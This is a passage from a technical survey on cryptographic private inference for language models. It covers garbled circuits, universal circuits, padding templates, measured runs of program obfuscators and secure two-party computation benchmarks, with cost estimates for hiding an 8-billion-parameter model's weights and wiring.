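Nobody has proved that this loss is unavoidable. Jain and Jin describe an informal argument that it might be, but they avoid it when there is a short mathematical proof that two circuits are equivalent. The security proof can then follow the steps of that proof, changing the circuit a few gates at a time. Shared and copied key-value heads would probably qualify, since a few lines of algebra show that they give the same result. However, their obfuscator works gate by gate and preserves the circuit's topology (its wiring diagram), so a provider who wanted to keep the wiring secret would presumably have to convert the model to a standard wiring first.

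Researchers who might use iO still consider it impractical. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, designed a signature scheme whose security depends on obfuscated circuits, but implemented it without the obfuscation. They call iO with solid security proofs "largely impractical". In the best result they cite, the size of the obfuscated circuit is quasilinear in the size of the original, meaning it grows slightly faster than proportionally, and even that was too much for their purpose. Prototype running times are a better guide to actual speed than these growth rates.

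### Why a garbled circuit shows its wiring

The impossibility theorem applies when the client can keep a program and run it alone, as often as it likes. If the provider takes part in every run, the client never holds such a program, and cryptography can achieve the ideal of "the output and nothing else". Garbled circuits come close to doing this. *IO Construction* describes the method for a circuit made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. In private inference, it would work as follows:

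1. For each wire, the provider draws two random keys, one that stands for 0 and one for 1.
2. For each gate, the provider makes a table with four entries, one for each combination of inputs. Each entry contains the key for the correct output, encrypted under the two matching input keys. The provider then shuffles the entries.
3. The provider sends all the tables, along with the keys that match the bits of its weights. The client gets the keys for its prompt through oblivious transfer, a protocol that keeps the provider from learning which keys the client took.
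4. The client goes through the gates in order. At each table, its two keys open exactly one entry, which contains the key for the next wire.
5. For the final wires, the provider supplies a list that shows which key means 0 and which means 1.

Suppose a gate's inputs are 1 and 0 and its output is 1. The client has one key for each input wire, and the two keys together open the entry for that combination. The entry contains the output wire's key for 1. This key looks random, so the client doesn't learn that it stands for 1 or that the input keys stood for 1 and 0.

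The client needs the complete wiring diagram to know which keys to try on which table. From a language model's diagram, it can count the heads and layers and recognise the wiring of a softmax. It can also find the width of a matrix product by counting the products combined in each output number. If the width is 4,096, there are 4,096 of them.

The formal definition in *IO Construction* makes the same limitation explicit. The simulator that imitates the client's view receives the circuit along with the output, so the circuit is public and the proof shows only that the values on the wires stay hidden. According to a footnote, using a universal circuit would remove this leak but increase the circuit's size somewhat.

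### Universal circuits

A universal circuit has a fixed, public wiring diagram and an extra set of inputs, called program bits. With the right program bits $p_C$, it behaves like any chosen circuit $C$ up to a maximum size $n$:

$$UC_n(p_C, x) = C(x)$$

Liu, Yu and colleagues explain in *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits* how this leads to private function evaluation. The provider enters $p_C$ as its secret input, the client enters $x$, and the two run an ordinary secure protocol on the universal circuit. The client sees the wiring of $UC_n$, which is the same for every model up to the maximum size. If the underlying protocol is secure against a malicious party, the combined protocol is too.

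Leslie Valiant published the main construction in 1976. He treated a circuit as a diagram of $n$ points, which stand for its inputs and gates, joined by arrows, with at most two arrows into and two out of each point. He built a larger, fixed diagram into which every such circuit fits. Each gate gets a reserved position, and each arrow becomes a path between two of these positions, with no two paths sharing a segment. In the finished circuit, the reserved positions hold gates that the program bits can set to any two-input operation. The other positions mostly hold switches, which pass two values straight through or swap them.

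Valiant built the large diagram from smaller ones of the same kind. Any diagram with two arrows in and out of each point splits into two simpler diagrams with at most one arrow each way, so he only needed a universal diagram for the simpler kind, two copies of which could be joined. To build one for $n$ points, he ordered the points and divided them into blocks of two. A hand-designed component called a supernode routes the connections within each block, and two half-size universal diagrams route the connections between blocks. He built the half-size diagrams the same way, repeating the process until the pieces were small enough to design by hand.

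The size follows from counting. A supernode for two points has 5 nodes, so each round of halving uses about $2.5n$ of them. There are about $\log_2 n$ rounds, and the final diagram needs two copies:

$$2 \times 2.5n \times \log_2 n = 5n\log_2 n$$

Each node needs about one AND gate, and AND gates matter most in garbled circuits because modern versions handle XOR gates without sending any data. Valiant reached a size of $4.75n\log_2 n$ with blocks of four and a 19-node supernode. *Valiant's Universal Circuits Revisited* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2018) reports that this stayed the smallest known size for over four decades, and reduces it to $4.5n\log_2 n$. Liu and colleagues went back to blocks of two and joined the pieces differently, so that $n$ of the switches in each round need only one setting and plain wires can replace them. This leaves $1.5n$ nodes per round and $3n\log_2 n$ overall,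 the smallest size in their comparison.

They also built universal circuits for standard test cases:

| Circuit | Inputs and gates ($n$) | AND gates in the universal circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit addition | 342 | 6,930 | 20 |
| 32-bit multiplication | 12,202 | 439,000 | 36 |
| SHA-256 hash | 201,206 | 9.65 million | 48 |

The ratios are slightly lower than $3\log_2 n$, because the formula leaves out smaller terms that reduce the total.

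The logarithm is provably unavoidable in any universal circuit. Each of $n$ gates can take its inputs from any of roughly $n$ places, so describing a circuit takes on the order of $n\log n$ bits. Circuits of this size compute so many different functions that the program also needs at least on the order of $n\log n$ bits. Each gate reads only two wires, so the universal circuit needs at least that order of gates. The constant 3 is less certain. Liu and colleagues proved that their own framework can't go below $2.95n\log_2 n$, but a different framework might. Zhao and colleagues had earlier proved a limit of $3.64n\log_2 n$ for Valiant's framework, and Liu and colleagues got below it by changing the framework.

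The theorem doesn't cover every way of hiding a circuit either. Liu and colleagues note that private function evaluation can work without universal circuits, and they name a protocol by Katz and Malka as the most efficient alternative. Its computation grows only linearly with $n$, but it relies on public-key encryption, which makes each gate slow to evaluate.

Valiant's design also makes poor use of a GPU, which is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once. The longest chain of dependent steps in Valiant's circuit grows in proportion to $n$, and those steps must run one after another. Liu and colleagues cite a design by Cook and Hoover that keeps the chain about as short as in the original circuit. But the size of Cook and Hoover's circuit grows with $n^3d/\log n$, where $d$ is the length of the original circuit's longest chain, so it is impractical for anything as large as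 a language model.

### A rough estimate for one token

A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. It rests on these assumptions:

- To generate one token, the model does about one multiply-add per parameter, or 8 billion in total. The estimate leaves out softmax, normalisation and the other steps that don't use the weight matrices.
- Each multiply-add takes 150 AND gates. This is about right for 8-bit whole numbers: a simple multiplier needs roughly 120, and adding the product to a running total of about 32 bits needs another 30.
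- Each AND gate takes 32 bytes of garbled data. The basic table has four entries, but optimised schemes need only two, at 128 bits each.

The circuit then has 1.2 trillion AND gates, and its garbled form takes

$$8\times10^9 \times 150 \times 32 \approx 3.8\times10^{13}\text{ bytes}$$

or about 38 TB. The provider has to prepare and send a new garbled circuit for every token, because each one is safe to use only once. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, that takes about eight and a half hours. This already protects the prompt and the weights, while the wiring stays visible.

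For the universal version, $n$ must be at least 1.2 trillion, so $3\log_2 n$ is about 120. The data grows to about 4.6 petabytes, which would take 43 days to send. This figure is too low, because $n$ also counts inputs, XOR gates and the extra gates that copy a value when more than two others need it. If there are three of these for every AND gate, which is a plausible guess, $n$ is 4.8 trillion and the total is about 19 petabytes. Hiding the wiring therefore takes an estimated 120 to 500 times as much data as hiding only the weights.

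The logarithm in this result comes from a theorem, but the 32 bytes, the 150 gates and the factor of 3 depend on current methods. Some protocols also do better than garbling every multiplication, by multiplying whole numbers directly instead of bit by bit. The estimate therefore describes one well-understood method and is a poor guide to the best possible protocol.

Hiding the structure doesn't have to change the output, because obfuscation, garbling and universal circuits all preserve the function of the circuit they start with, except for a negligible chance of error in some versions. In this example, any change would come from using 8-bit whole numbers. A provider could instead build a circuit for the model's original floating-point arithmetic, with the same rounding and the same order of additions. That circuit would produce the same bits as the original model, but it would need more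 than 150 AND gates for each multiply-add.

### Padding within a public template

A universal circuit hides far more than most providers need. It makes a language model indistinguishable from every other circuit of the same size, including ones that sort lists or compute hashes. If the client already knows it is using a transformer, the provider only has to hide which transformer. The provider can publish a template with maximum dimensions and fit its model inside. The lower bound for universal circuits doesn't apply to this template, because the template only has to represent a small family of circuits.

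To widen a matrix, the provider fills the extra rows and columns with zeros. With the small matrix from the Talaria example:

$$[1,2,0]\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&3&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} = [2,7,0]$$

The answer is still $[2,7]$, followed by a zero, but the computer does nine multiplications instead of four. For a square matrix of width 4,096, padding to 8,192 raises the work per token from 16.8 million multiply-adds to 67.1 million, a factor of four. Doubling only one side of a matrix doubles the work. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, the feed-forward matrices have sides of 4,096 and 14,336, and the provider might pad only the shorter one.

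Dummy layers are simpler because a layer with residual additions leaves the data unchanged if its final matrices contain only zeros. A provider who doubles every width and pads 32 layers to 48 does about six times as much matrix work.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the methods compare as follows:

| What the provider hides from the client | Garbled data per token | Sending time at 10 gigabits per second |
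|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 38 TB | 8.5 hours |
| Weights, and widths up to twice the real ones | 154 TB | 34 hours |
| Weights and all wiring, counting only AND gates | 4.6 PB | 43 days |
| Weights and all wiring, counting other gates too | 19 PB | 180 days |

The second row assumes that every matrix becomes four times as large. Even so, padding needs only about a thirtieth as much data as the smaller universal circuit.

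Padding works only if the client can't see the numbers that pass through the model. A client who noticed that half the entries in every row were always zero would know the real width. Garbled circuits hide these numbers. In Talaria, the confidential virtual machine has access to them, so keeping the width secret would depend on that machine's isolation, as keeping the weights secret already does.

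Some steps, such as normalisation, also need adjusting for the padding. Many models normalise a row by dividing it by the square root of its average squared entry. If half the entries are padding zeros, that average is half what it should be, and the results are too large by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The provider can correct this by dividing the learned scale by $\sqrt{2}$, but rounding may then change the last bits of the result. Rescaling isn't enough for layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average, because the subtraction turns the padding zeros into other numbers. The template would have to take the real width as a secret input.

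A template hides only the choices that its designer anticipated. To conceal which of three activation functions a model uses, the protocol can compute all three and secretly select one, but it then does the work of all three. A provider with an unusual activation function, such as the one in gpt-oss, would have to include it in the public template, which would reveal that some model might use it. A universal circuit can hide even a completely new operation, as long as the operation fits within the size limit.

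In a mixture-of-experts model, the provider can also pad the number of experts run per token. A model that uses 4 experts can run 8 and give the extra 4 zero weight, which doubles the expert computation. Hiding which experts a token needs takes more computation, because the most direct method, as with Talaria, is to run all the experts in the model.

How much work this adds depends on how sparse the model is. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token (Mistral AI, *Mistral Large 4*, October 2026). Running every expert would use up to about 21 times as many parameters per token. The ratio of total to active parameters is about 23 for gpt-oss-120b and 8.5 for Solar Open. A protocol could do less work by secretly selecting the chosen experts' weights and multiplying only by those. With an ordinary circuit, it would still have to read every expert's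 weights, because skipping an expert would reveal that it was not chosen.

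## Measured runs of program obfuscators

Other researchers have built and timed cryptographic obfuscators since 2014, whereas Huang and colleagues dismissed heavy obfuscation as too slow without testing it. The functions they obfuscated are tiny compared with a language model. In most cases the client also knew the circuit in advance and the obfuscator hid only a secret number inside it, which is closer to hiding a model's weights than its structure.

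### The first prototypes

Apon, Huang and colleagues described the first working obfuscator in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (2014). They tested it on point functions, which return 1 for one secret input and 0 for every other, like a password check. The largest had 16 input bits and 15 AND gates.

The obfuscator works in three steps:

1. It converts the function into pairs of matrices. Each pair belongs to one input bit and has one matrix for 0 and one for 1. To run the program, the client picks the matrix from each pair that matches its input and multiplies them in order. One entry of the product gives the answer.
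2. It replaces each matrix $B_j$ with $R_{j-1}B_jR_j^{-1}$, where every $R$ is a random matrix. Neighbouring random matrices cancel in the full product, so the answer stays the same.
3. It encodes every entry with a multilinear map. The map lets anyone add and multiply encoded numbers, up to a preset number of multiplications, and then test whether the result is zero. It doesn't let them read the numbers, or treat an input bit as 0 in one place and 1 in another.

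Encoding expands the program to 31 GB. The 16-bit function needs 16 pairs of 18-by-18 matrices, which have 10,368 entries in total. Each entry starts as a 0 or a 1 and becomes a number of about 3.2 MB. These encoded entries account for nearly all of the program's size.

Obfuscating this function took 6.5 hours on 32 processor cores, and each evaluation took 11 minutes. Apon and colleagues set the security parameter to 52, so the best known attack should take about $2^{52}$ steps. They called 52 the smallest "reasonable" value to experiment with.

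Apon and colleagues also published an obfuscated 14-bit point function and challenged others to find its secret input. The program was 25 GB and each evaluation took 245 minutes, so trying all 16,384 inputs would have taken more than seven years. In *Bad directions in cryptographic hash functions* (2015), Daniel Bernstein and three colleagues describe how they sped up the evaluation and found the secret in about 17.5 minutes on 22 machines. Among other changes, they multiplied a single row by each matrix in turn instead of multiplying whole matrices together. For 18-by-18 matrices, this reduces each step from 5,832 multiplications to 324. Apon and colleagues adopted the improvements, and their evaluation time for the 16-bit function fell from about 3.3 hours to 11 minutes.

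Anyone who holds an obfuscated program can run it on every input, and no obfuscator can prevent that. Bernstein and his colleagues relied on this instead of breaking the multilinear map.

The 2014 prototype left some structure visible. To meet the formal definition of iO, a program has to read its input bits in a fixed order. It also has to pad its matrices, because AND and XOR gates produce matrices of different widths. Apon and colleagues skipped the fixed order in their tests, where everyone already knew that the program was a point function.

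In *Idea*, Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015) tried to hide the circuit too, by obfuscating a universal circuit. Their final zero test didn't work, so no obfuscated program returned an answer. For a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, they estimated that obfuscation would take $10^{27}$ years, the obfuscated program would fill 20 zettabytes and each evaluation would take 130 million years.

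Most of this came from the way Banescu and colleagues converted circuits into matrices, which quadruples the program's length with each level of AND gates. Ten levels need about a million matrix pairs, and twenty need about a trillion. A universal circuit has many more levels than the circuit it simulates, and they used one of the less efficient universal circuits. They presented their figures as an upper bound that better methods might reduce "perhaps even dramatically". Their estimate is therefore a poor guide to the minimum needed to hide a circuit.

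### A pseudorandom function with 62,000 gates

Carmer, Malozemoff and Raykova (2017), in *5Gen-C*, obfuscated a much larger circuit for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The circuit had 62,227 gates, a 64-bit key, 12 input bits and 12 output bits. With a security parameter of 80 and 2 TB of memory, obfuscation took 3.7 hours and produced a 120 GB program, and one evaluation took 67 minutes. With a 128-bit key, obfuscation took about as long, but the evaluation ran out of memory.

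Their other runs show that the number of gates is a poor predictor of time and size. These three circuits have about the same number:

| Input bits | Gates | Degree the map must support | Encoded values | Obfuscation time | Program size | Evaluation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, as two 4-bit symbols | 31,431 | 33 | 1,064 | 2.2 hours | 13 GB | 29 minutes |
| 8, as one 8-bit symbol | 29,889 | 7 | 67,872 | 10 hours | 121 GB | 4.9 minutes |
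| 12, as two 6-bit symbols | 32,998 | 33 | 9,840 | 3.7 hours | 119 GB | 42 minutes |

A symbol here is a group of input bits that the circuit represents with one wire for each possible value, and only the wire for the actual value carries a 1. A 4-bit symbol therefore needs 16 wires and an 8-bit symbol needs 256. One large symbol allows a shorter chain of multiplications but requires far more encoded values.

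The degree measures how multiplications build up. Multiplying two values adds their degrees, so squaring a value of degree 1 ten times in a row gives a degree of 1,024. With the multilinear maps available in 2017, running time grew exponentially with the degree the map had to support. Adding a third symbol to the pseudorandom function would have raised this degree from 33 to 161, which Carmer and colleagues considered too high to run. AES, a standard cipher with ten rounds, had a degree of 128 for one round and more than 2,000 for two.

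The client can see every gate in this design, because it has to know which encoded values to add and which to multiply. Carmer and colleagues point out that a universal circuit would hide the gates, but they didn't need one, since only the key was secret. They also had to assume more security than iO guarantees, because changing the key changes the function.

The 2014 and 2017 prototypes used a multilinear map called CLT, which Coron, Lepoint and Tibouchi published in 2013. Cryptographers later attacked obfuscators built on CLT, including some that use matrices, as the 2014 prototype does. Another attack broke a close relative of the 2017 design, but only for a circuit that multiplies an odd number of inputs. Carmer and colleagues believed that pseudorandom functions escaped the known attacks because they lack the regular structure those attacks exploit, but they had no proof. Banescu and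 colleagues used a different type of map, but cryptographers have also attacked obfuscators built from that type. A trustworthy obfuscator might therefore be slower than any of these.

### Where the 32-bit AND figure comes from

Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, use a smaller example to argue that obfuscation is impractical. They write that obfuscating an AND of 32 bits takes an estimated 23.5 minutes and produces an 11.6 GB program that needs 77 seconds per evaluation. They are arguing for their own system, SLIP, which divides a model between a trusted machine and an untrusted one. An earlier paper on the system, *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), had already ruled out cryptographic obfuscation for even small machine-learning models. SLIP doesn't hide the model's structure, because its designers assume that the attacker knows the architecture.

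Jain and colleagues took the figures from *Implementing Token-Based Obfuscation under (Ring) LWE* (Chen, Genise and colleagues, 2018), which implements token-based obfuscation rather than iO. In token-based obfuscation, the client needs a new token from the holder of a secret key for every input, so the provider can limit how often the client runs the program. In private inference, however, the provider would see the prompt when it issued the token, unless another protocol hid it.

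Token-based obfuscation has a firmer basis than the multilinear maps because its security depends on learning with errors (LWE), which cryptographers have studied extensively. LWE is the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small error. Chen and colleagues describe the token-based approach as potentially more practical than iO, so the 32-bit figures are probably lower than what iO would need for the same function.

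### How Diamond iO works

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, propose a design that hides the whole circuit. Many earlier constructions start from functional encryption, in which a key tied to a circuit $C$ turns an encrypted $x$ into $C(x)$ and reveals nothing else. To let the client choose $x$, those constructions run the encryption algorithm inside the decryption algorithm, once for every input bit. Diamond iO replaces this with matrix products. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, sets out the process, which in outline goes like this:

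1. The provider encrypts a description of $C$ with FHE, together with the key $K$ of a pseudorandom function.
2. The provider packs the encrypted circuit, the FHE decryption key and a row of zeros into a noisy vector that depends on a secret vector $s$. The zeros reserve space for the client's input. The client can compute with the packed values but can't extract $s$ or the decryption key.
3. For each input position, the provider supplies one matrix for 0 and one for 1. The client multiplies the starting vector by the matrices that match its input. For the input 101, it computes $pK_{1,1}K_{2,0}K_{3,1}$, which replaces the zeros with 1, 0 and 1.
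4. The client runs the encrypted circuit on this input and then performs the FHE decryption, both on the packed values. This gives $C(x)$ hidden under a mask.
5. The client uses another matrix from the provider to compute the same mask, and subtracts it.

For each output bit, this leaves

$$\lceil q/2\rceil\, C(x) + \text{PRF}(K,x) + \text{a small error}$$

where all arithmetic wraps around at a large number $q$. The pseudorandom value lies between $-q/4$ and $q/4$ and conceals the error, which might otherwise leak information about the secrets. Suppose $q$ is 1,000, the output bit is 1, the pseudorandom value is 120 and the error is 3. The client gets 623, which is closer to 500 than to 0 or 1,000, so it reads a 1. If the bit were 0, the client would get 123 and read a 0.

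The matrices in step 3 also change $s$, so every input has its own secret vector. Otherwise, a client could compute the packed vectors for two inputs that differ in one bit and subtract them. The masks would cancel and the difference would reveal $s$. The design needs only two matrices per input bit to give the client a different packed vector for each of the $2^L$ inputs of length $L$.

These steps are secure only for circuits whose outputs look random. For any other circuit, the provider first combines the output with a hash of the input, and the client removes the hash at the end to get exactly $C(x)$.

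Diamond iO hides the operations of a circuit $C$ by encrypting its description. The client always evaluates the same public function, which takes that encrypted description as an input. To hide a model's wiring this way, a provider would still need that function to be a universal circuit or something similar.

The security proof relies on LWE and on two newer assumptions, evasive LWE and all-product LWE. Suegami and colleagues introduced all-product LWE themselves. Other cryptographers published attacks on some versions of evasive LWE in 2025. According to Suegami, either an extra rounding step or a fixed, honestly designed pseudorandom function prevents these attacks.

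### What has run so far

Suegami works on Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation project to make iO practical. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a Zero Knowledge newsletter about a podcast interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB program. The newsletter doesn't give the gate count, evaluation time or security level.

In his 2025 talk, Suegami listed what the team's implementation still lacked:

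- It could perform only linear operations on the encrypted data.
- Its pseudorandom function couldn't be proven secure.
- It encrypted a fixed key instead of a whole circuit.
- It left out the hash that extends the method to general circuits.

He added that the parameters might be too optimistic for security. Only the step that inserts the input bits followed the theory exactly. If the 4-bit run used this version, the six hours were for an incomplete obfuscator that hid a key but not a circuit.

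Suegami and colleagues revised their paper in June 2026 with estimates for a complete system. They calculate that inserting the input is at least $2^{118}$ times faster than the equivalent step in earlier constructions and takes less than $10^{-31}$% of the estimated evaluation time. Nearly all the rest goes to decrypting the underlying functional encryption, during which the client runs the encrypted circuit. The 2025 implementation had completed the input step but still lacked most of the operations needed for decryption.

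At that percentage, the whole evaluation would take more than $10^{24}$ seconds, or about 30 quadrillion years, even if inserting the input took only a nanosecond. The revision removes one bottleneck, but a complete evaluation is still far from feasible with the parameters behind this estimate.

PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of the Ethereum Foundation group that runs the project, scheduled an obfuscated program with at least 64 input bits, up from 4, for the third quarter of 2026. It describes this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". In May the roadmap was 10% complete, and the team was still working on multiplication over encrypted data, a first-quarter task that later steps depend on. The June revision contains estimates but no 64-bit run.

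### Comparison with one token of a language model

For inputs as short as these, a lookup table of all the answers works as well as an obfuscator, because it reveals nothing about how the provider computed them. The client sees every answer, but could also get them all by running an obfuscated program on every input. The last column below gives the size of such a lookup table, and a dash marks a figure missing from the sources above.

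| Function | Input bits | Gates | Obfuscation time | Program size | Evaluation time | Security parameter | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point function, 2014 | 16 | 15 | 6.5 hours | 31 GB | 11 minutes | 52 | 8 KB |
| 2-bit multiplier, 2015 (estimate) | 4 | 1 to 8 AND gates per output bit | $10^{27}$ years | 20 ZB | 130 million years | – | 8 bytes |
| Pseudorandom function, 2017 | 12 | 62,227 | 3.7 hours | 120 GB | 67 minutes | 80 | 6 KB |
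| AND, token-based, 2018 (estimate) | 32 | 31 | 23.5 minutes | 11.6 GB | 77 seconds | – | 0.5 GB |
| Machina iO circuit | 4 | – | over 6 hours | 50 GB | – | – | 2 bytes per output bit |

In every row with a known program size, the lookup table is smaller. For the token-based AND, though, a table would give the client answers that the provider might have withheld. At 64 input bits, a table with one output bit per input would need more than 2 exabytes, so obfuscation would start to offer something a table can't. Researchers have obfuscated a few special functions with longer inputs. Carmer and colleagues mention an 80-bit point function and a simple pattern-matching machine with 68 input bits. But Apon and colleagues note that a provider can protect a point function much more easily by publishing a hash of the secret input.

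A language model needs far longer inputs than the 2017 circuit's 12 bits, which are too few to specify even one token at the earlier figure of 17 bits per token. A lookup table giving the next token for every possible prompt would need about 37 GB for two-token prompts and nearly 5 petabytes for three-token prompts, so it could replace an obfuscator only for very short prompts.

The circuits are also far smaller than a language model. By the earlier estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 trillion AND gates per token, roughly 19 million times as many as the 2017 circuit. Multiplying the 2017 results by 19 million gives a program of 2.3 exabytes and an evaluation time of about 2,500 years per token. This extrapolation is unreliable, because circuits with nearly equal gate counts differed about ninefold in program size.

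With the obfuscators of 2017, the true figures would be much higher. Attention multiplies queries, keys and values, which all depend on the layer's input, so each layer at least triples the degree. Squaring the numbers in the feed-forward part, about the simplest nonlinear function, would then double it. Over 32 layers, the degree would grow by a factor of $6^{32}$, or about $10^{25}$, even without softmax, while Carmer and colleagues couldn't run a circuit with a degree of 161.

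A different design could also do much better than the straight-line estimate. Diamond iO, for example, runs the circuit under homomorphic encryption and doesn't use the multilinear maps that made high degrees so slow. Programmers may also find large speedups, as Bernstein and his colleagues did when they cut a search from several years to minutes. No one has yet used either approach in a measured run of a complete obfuscator on anything close to a language model.

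## Benchmarks of protocols in which the client takes part

Garbling a whole 8-billion-parameter model takes about 38 TB of data per token, by the earlier estimate. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) protocols for neural networks need far less, because they use a different technique for each kind of step. But the client has to take part in those steps, so it learns what most of them are.

### How two parties compute a layer

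The two parties split every number in the layer into two random-looking shares, one each, and neither share alone reveals anything about the number. The shares add up to the number in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 100, the shares 40 and 61 stand for 1, because their sum, 101, wraps around to 1.

Many protocols use homomorphic encryption to multiply by weights. *OptiPrime* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which can be illustrated with the matrix from the Talaria example, with rows $[2,1]$ and $[0,3]$, and the input $[1,2]$. The client's share of the input is $[40,70]$ and the provider's is $[61,32]$.

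1. The client encrypts $[40,70]$ and sends it to the provider.
2. The provider adds its own share to the encrypted one. It now has an encryption of $[1,2]$, which it can't read.
3. The provider multiplies this by its weights, which gives an encryption of $[2,7]$. It subtracts a random $[90,25]$ and returns the result.
4. The client decrypts $[12,82]$ and keeps it as its new share. The provider's new share is $[90,25]$.

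The new shares add up to $[102,107]$, which wraps around to $[2,7]$, the correct product.

The parties can also do most of the encrypted work before the input arrives. Liu, Juuti and colleagues (2017), in *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations*, do this by preparing sets of numbers called dot-product triplets. For the first column of the matrix, $(2,0)$, the client picks the random numbers $(40,70)$. The parties then use homomorphic encryption to give the provider 50 and the client 30, which add up to $2\times40 + 0\times70 = 80$. When the input $[1,2]$ arrives, the client subtracts its random numbers and sends $[61,32]$. The provider computes $2\times61 + 0\times32 + 50 = 172$, which wraps around to 72. Adding the client's 30 gives 102, which wraps around to 2, the first entry of the product. The provider has to send its encrypted weights only once, but the parties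 need new triplets for every prediction, which for a language model means every token.

Neither party can apply a nonlinear function to its share alone. Suppose the modulus is 100 and the shares are 30 and 65, which add up to 95 and so represent −5. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, should give 0, but neither party can tell from its own share that the number is negative. The parties therefore run an interactive protocol, often a small garbled circuit, that adds the shares, applies the function and splits the result into new shares.

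Attention needs another interactive step, because queries and keys both depend on the prompt and neither party knows either of them. If the client holds $Q_c$ and $K_c$ and the provider holds $Q_p$ and $K_p$, the scores are

$$(Q_c+Q_p)(K_c+K_p)^{\top} = Q_cK_c^{\top} + Q_pK_p^{\top} + Q_cK_p^{\top} + Q_pK_c^{\top}$$

Each party can compute one of the first two products on its own. The last two combine shares from both parties, so the parties need encryption or triplets again.

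Li and colleagues report in their survey that a third party can help with matrix multiplication. With that help, matrix multiplication is no longer a major bottleneck, but softmax and GELU remain difficult. The client must also trust the third party not to combine its information with the provider's.

### What the client learns by taking part

The client must know some of the model's structure to do its part. In each linear step, it has to know how many numbers to encrypt and how many to expect back. In each nonlinear step, it runs half of a protocol written for a particular function. It can learn the order of operations and the number of layers from the sequence of these steps.

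Yu and colleagues write in their threat model that "the network architecture and tensor dimensions are public", and they use those dimensions to make their protocol faster. A ciphertext (an encrypted message) can hold thousands of numbers, but an earlier protocol called Cheetah fills much of that space with dummy values. Yu and colleagues arrange the numbers by the layer's channels, the parallel feature maps of an image network, which cuts the number of ciphertexts the provider returns by a factor of up to 128. A provider that wanted to hide the dimensions would need an arrangement that suits every model it might be running, and would probably lose some of this gain.

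MiniONN doesn't hide the sizes of the input and weight matrices or the choice of activation function either. Its designers suggest that a provider could add dummy layers to hide these. The client sees the shape of each weight matrix because it multiplies its random numbers by the provider's encrypted weights when the two prepare the triplets.

The protocol in *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) hides more, but it "does not completely hide the network architecture", since the client learns the number of layers and the size of each. The client doesn't learn which layers are convolutional (sliding a small filter of weights across an image) and which are fully connected (with a separate weight for every pair of input and output). It also doesn't learn the filter's size or how far the filter moves at each step. Juvekar and colleagues argue that these details are the ones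 "likely to be proprietary".

Gazelle can hide a layer's type and filter size because the provider does all the multiplication by weights. Suppose a layer takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels and returns another of the same size. The client encrypts 784 numbers and gets shares of 784 numbers back, but can't tell whether the provider used a 3-by-3 filter with 9 weights or a fully connected layer with 614,656. Sometimes the client can still guess the filter size from the size of the output. Without padding at the edges, a 5-by-5 filter shrinks the image to 24 by 24, so an output of 576 numbers would make a client suspect such a filter.

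This kind of hiding conceals little about a language model. In a transformer, nearly every weight matrix connects all its inputs to all its outputs, so the numbers of inputs and outputs determine its shape. A client that sees 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs can conclude that the matrix has 58.7 million entries. The client could probably also see the activation function, because Gazelle uses garbled circuits for the nonlinear steps, and a plain garbled circuit reveals its wiring.

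In *Popcorn*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) aim for the same level of secrecy as Gazelle but use a different nonlinear step. The provider multiplies an encrypted number by a random factor and sends the result to the client. If the number is 3 and the factor is −4, the client decrypts −12, applies ReLU and returns an encrypted 0. Because the factor was negative, the provider divides the reply by −4 and subtracts the result from the original number, which gives an encrypted 3, the correct output. If the number is −3, the client decrypts 12 and returns an encrypted 12. The provider divides this by −4 to get an encrypted −3, and subtracting that from the original number gives an encrypted 0.

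The random factor hides the sign from the client. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so Wang and colleagues also shuffle the numbers. They list the number of neurons per layer as the only part of the architecture that the client can see. But the client applies ReLU itself, so it also knows the activation function.

None of these protocols meets Li and colleagues' formal definition, because a simulator given only the prompt and the answer couldn't determine how many messages to produce or how long to make them. Juvekar and colleagues account for this by including the visible sizes in the definition their protocol has to meet. Their security claim therefore covers the weights and the hidden details of each layer, but not the number of layers or their sizes.

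### What the benchmarks measured

The first four results below come from Juvekar and colleagues, who compared Gazelle with MiniONN and CryptoNets, an older system that uses only homomorphic encryption. MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and ImageNet contains larger photographs. Traffic figures cover the online phase, and a dash marks a figure missing from these comparisons.

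| System | Test images | Time per image | Traffic per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets | MNIST | 297.5 seconds | 372 MB |
| Gazelle | MNIST | 0.03 seconds | 0.05 MB |
| MiniONN | CIFAR-10 | 72 seconds | 6.2 GB |
| Gazelle | CIFAR-10 | 3.6 seconds | 0.3 GB |
| OptiPrime, ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 2.9 seconds | – |
| OptiPrime, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 14.6 seconds | – |

On CIFAR-10, Gazelle was 20 times as fast as MiniONN, even though it reveals less of the structure. Hiding the filter size added no visible overhead here, because it followed from letting the provider do the multiplications. Gazelle also had other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding more.

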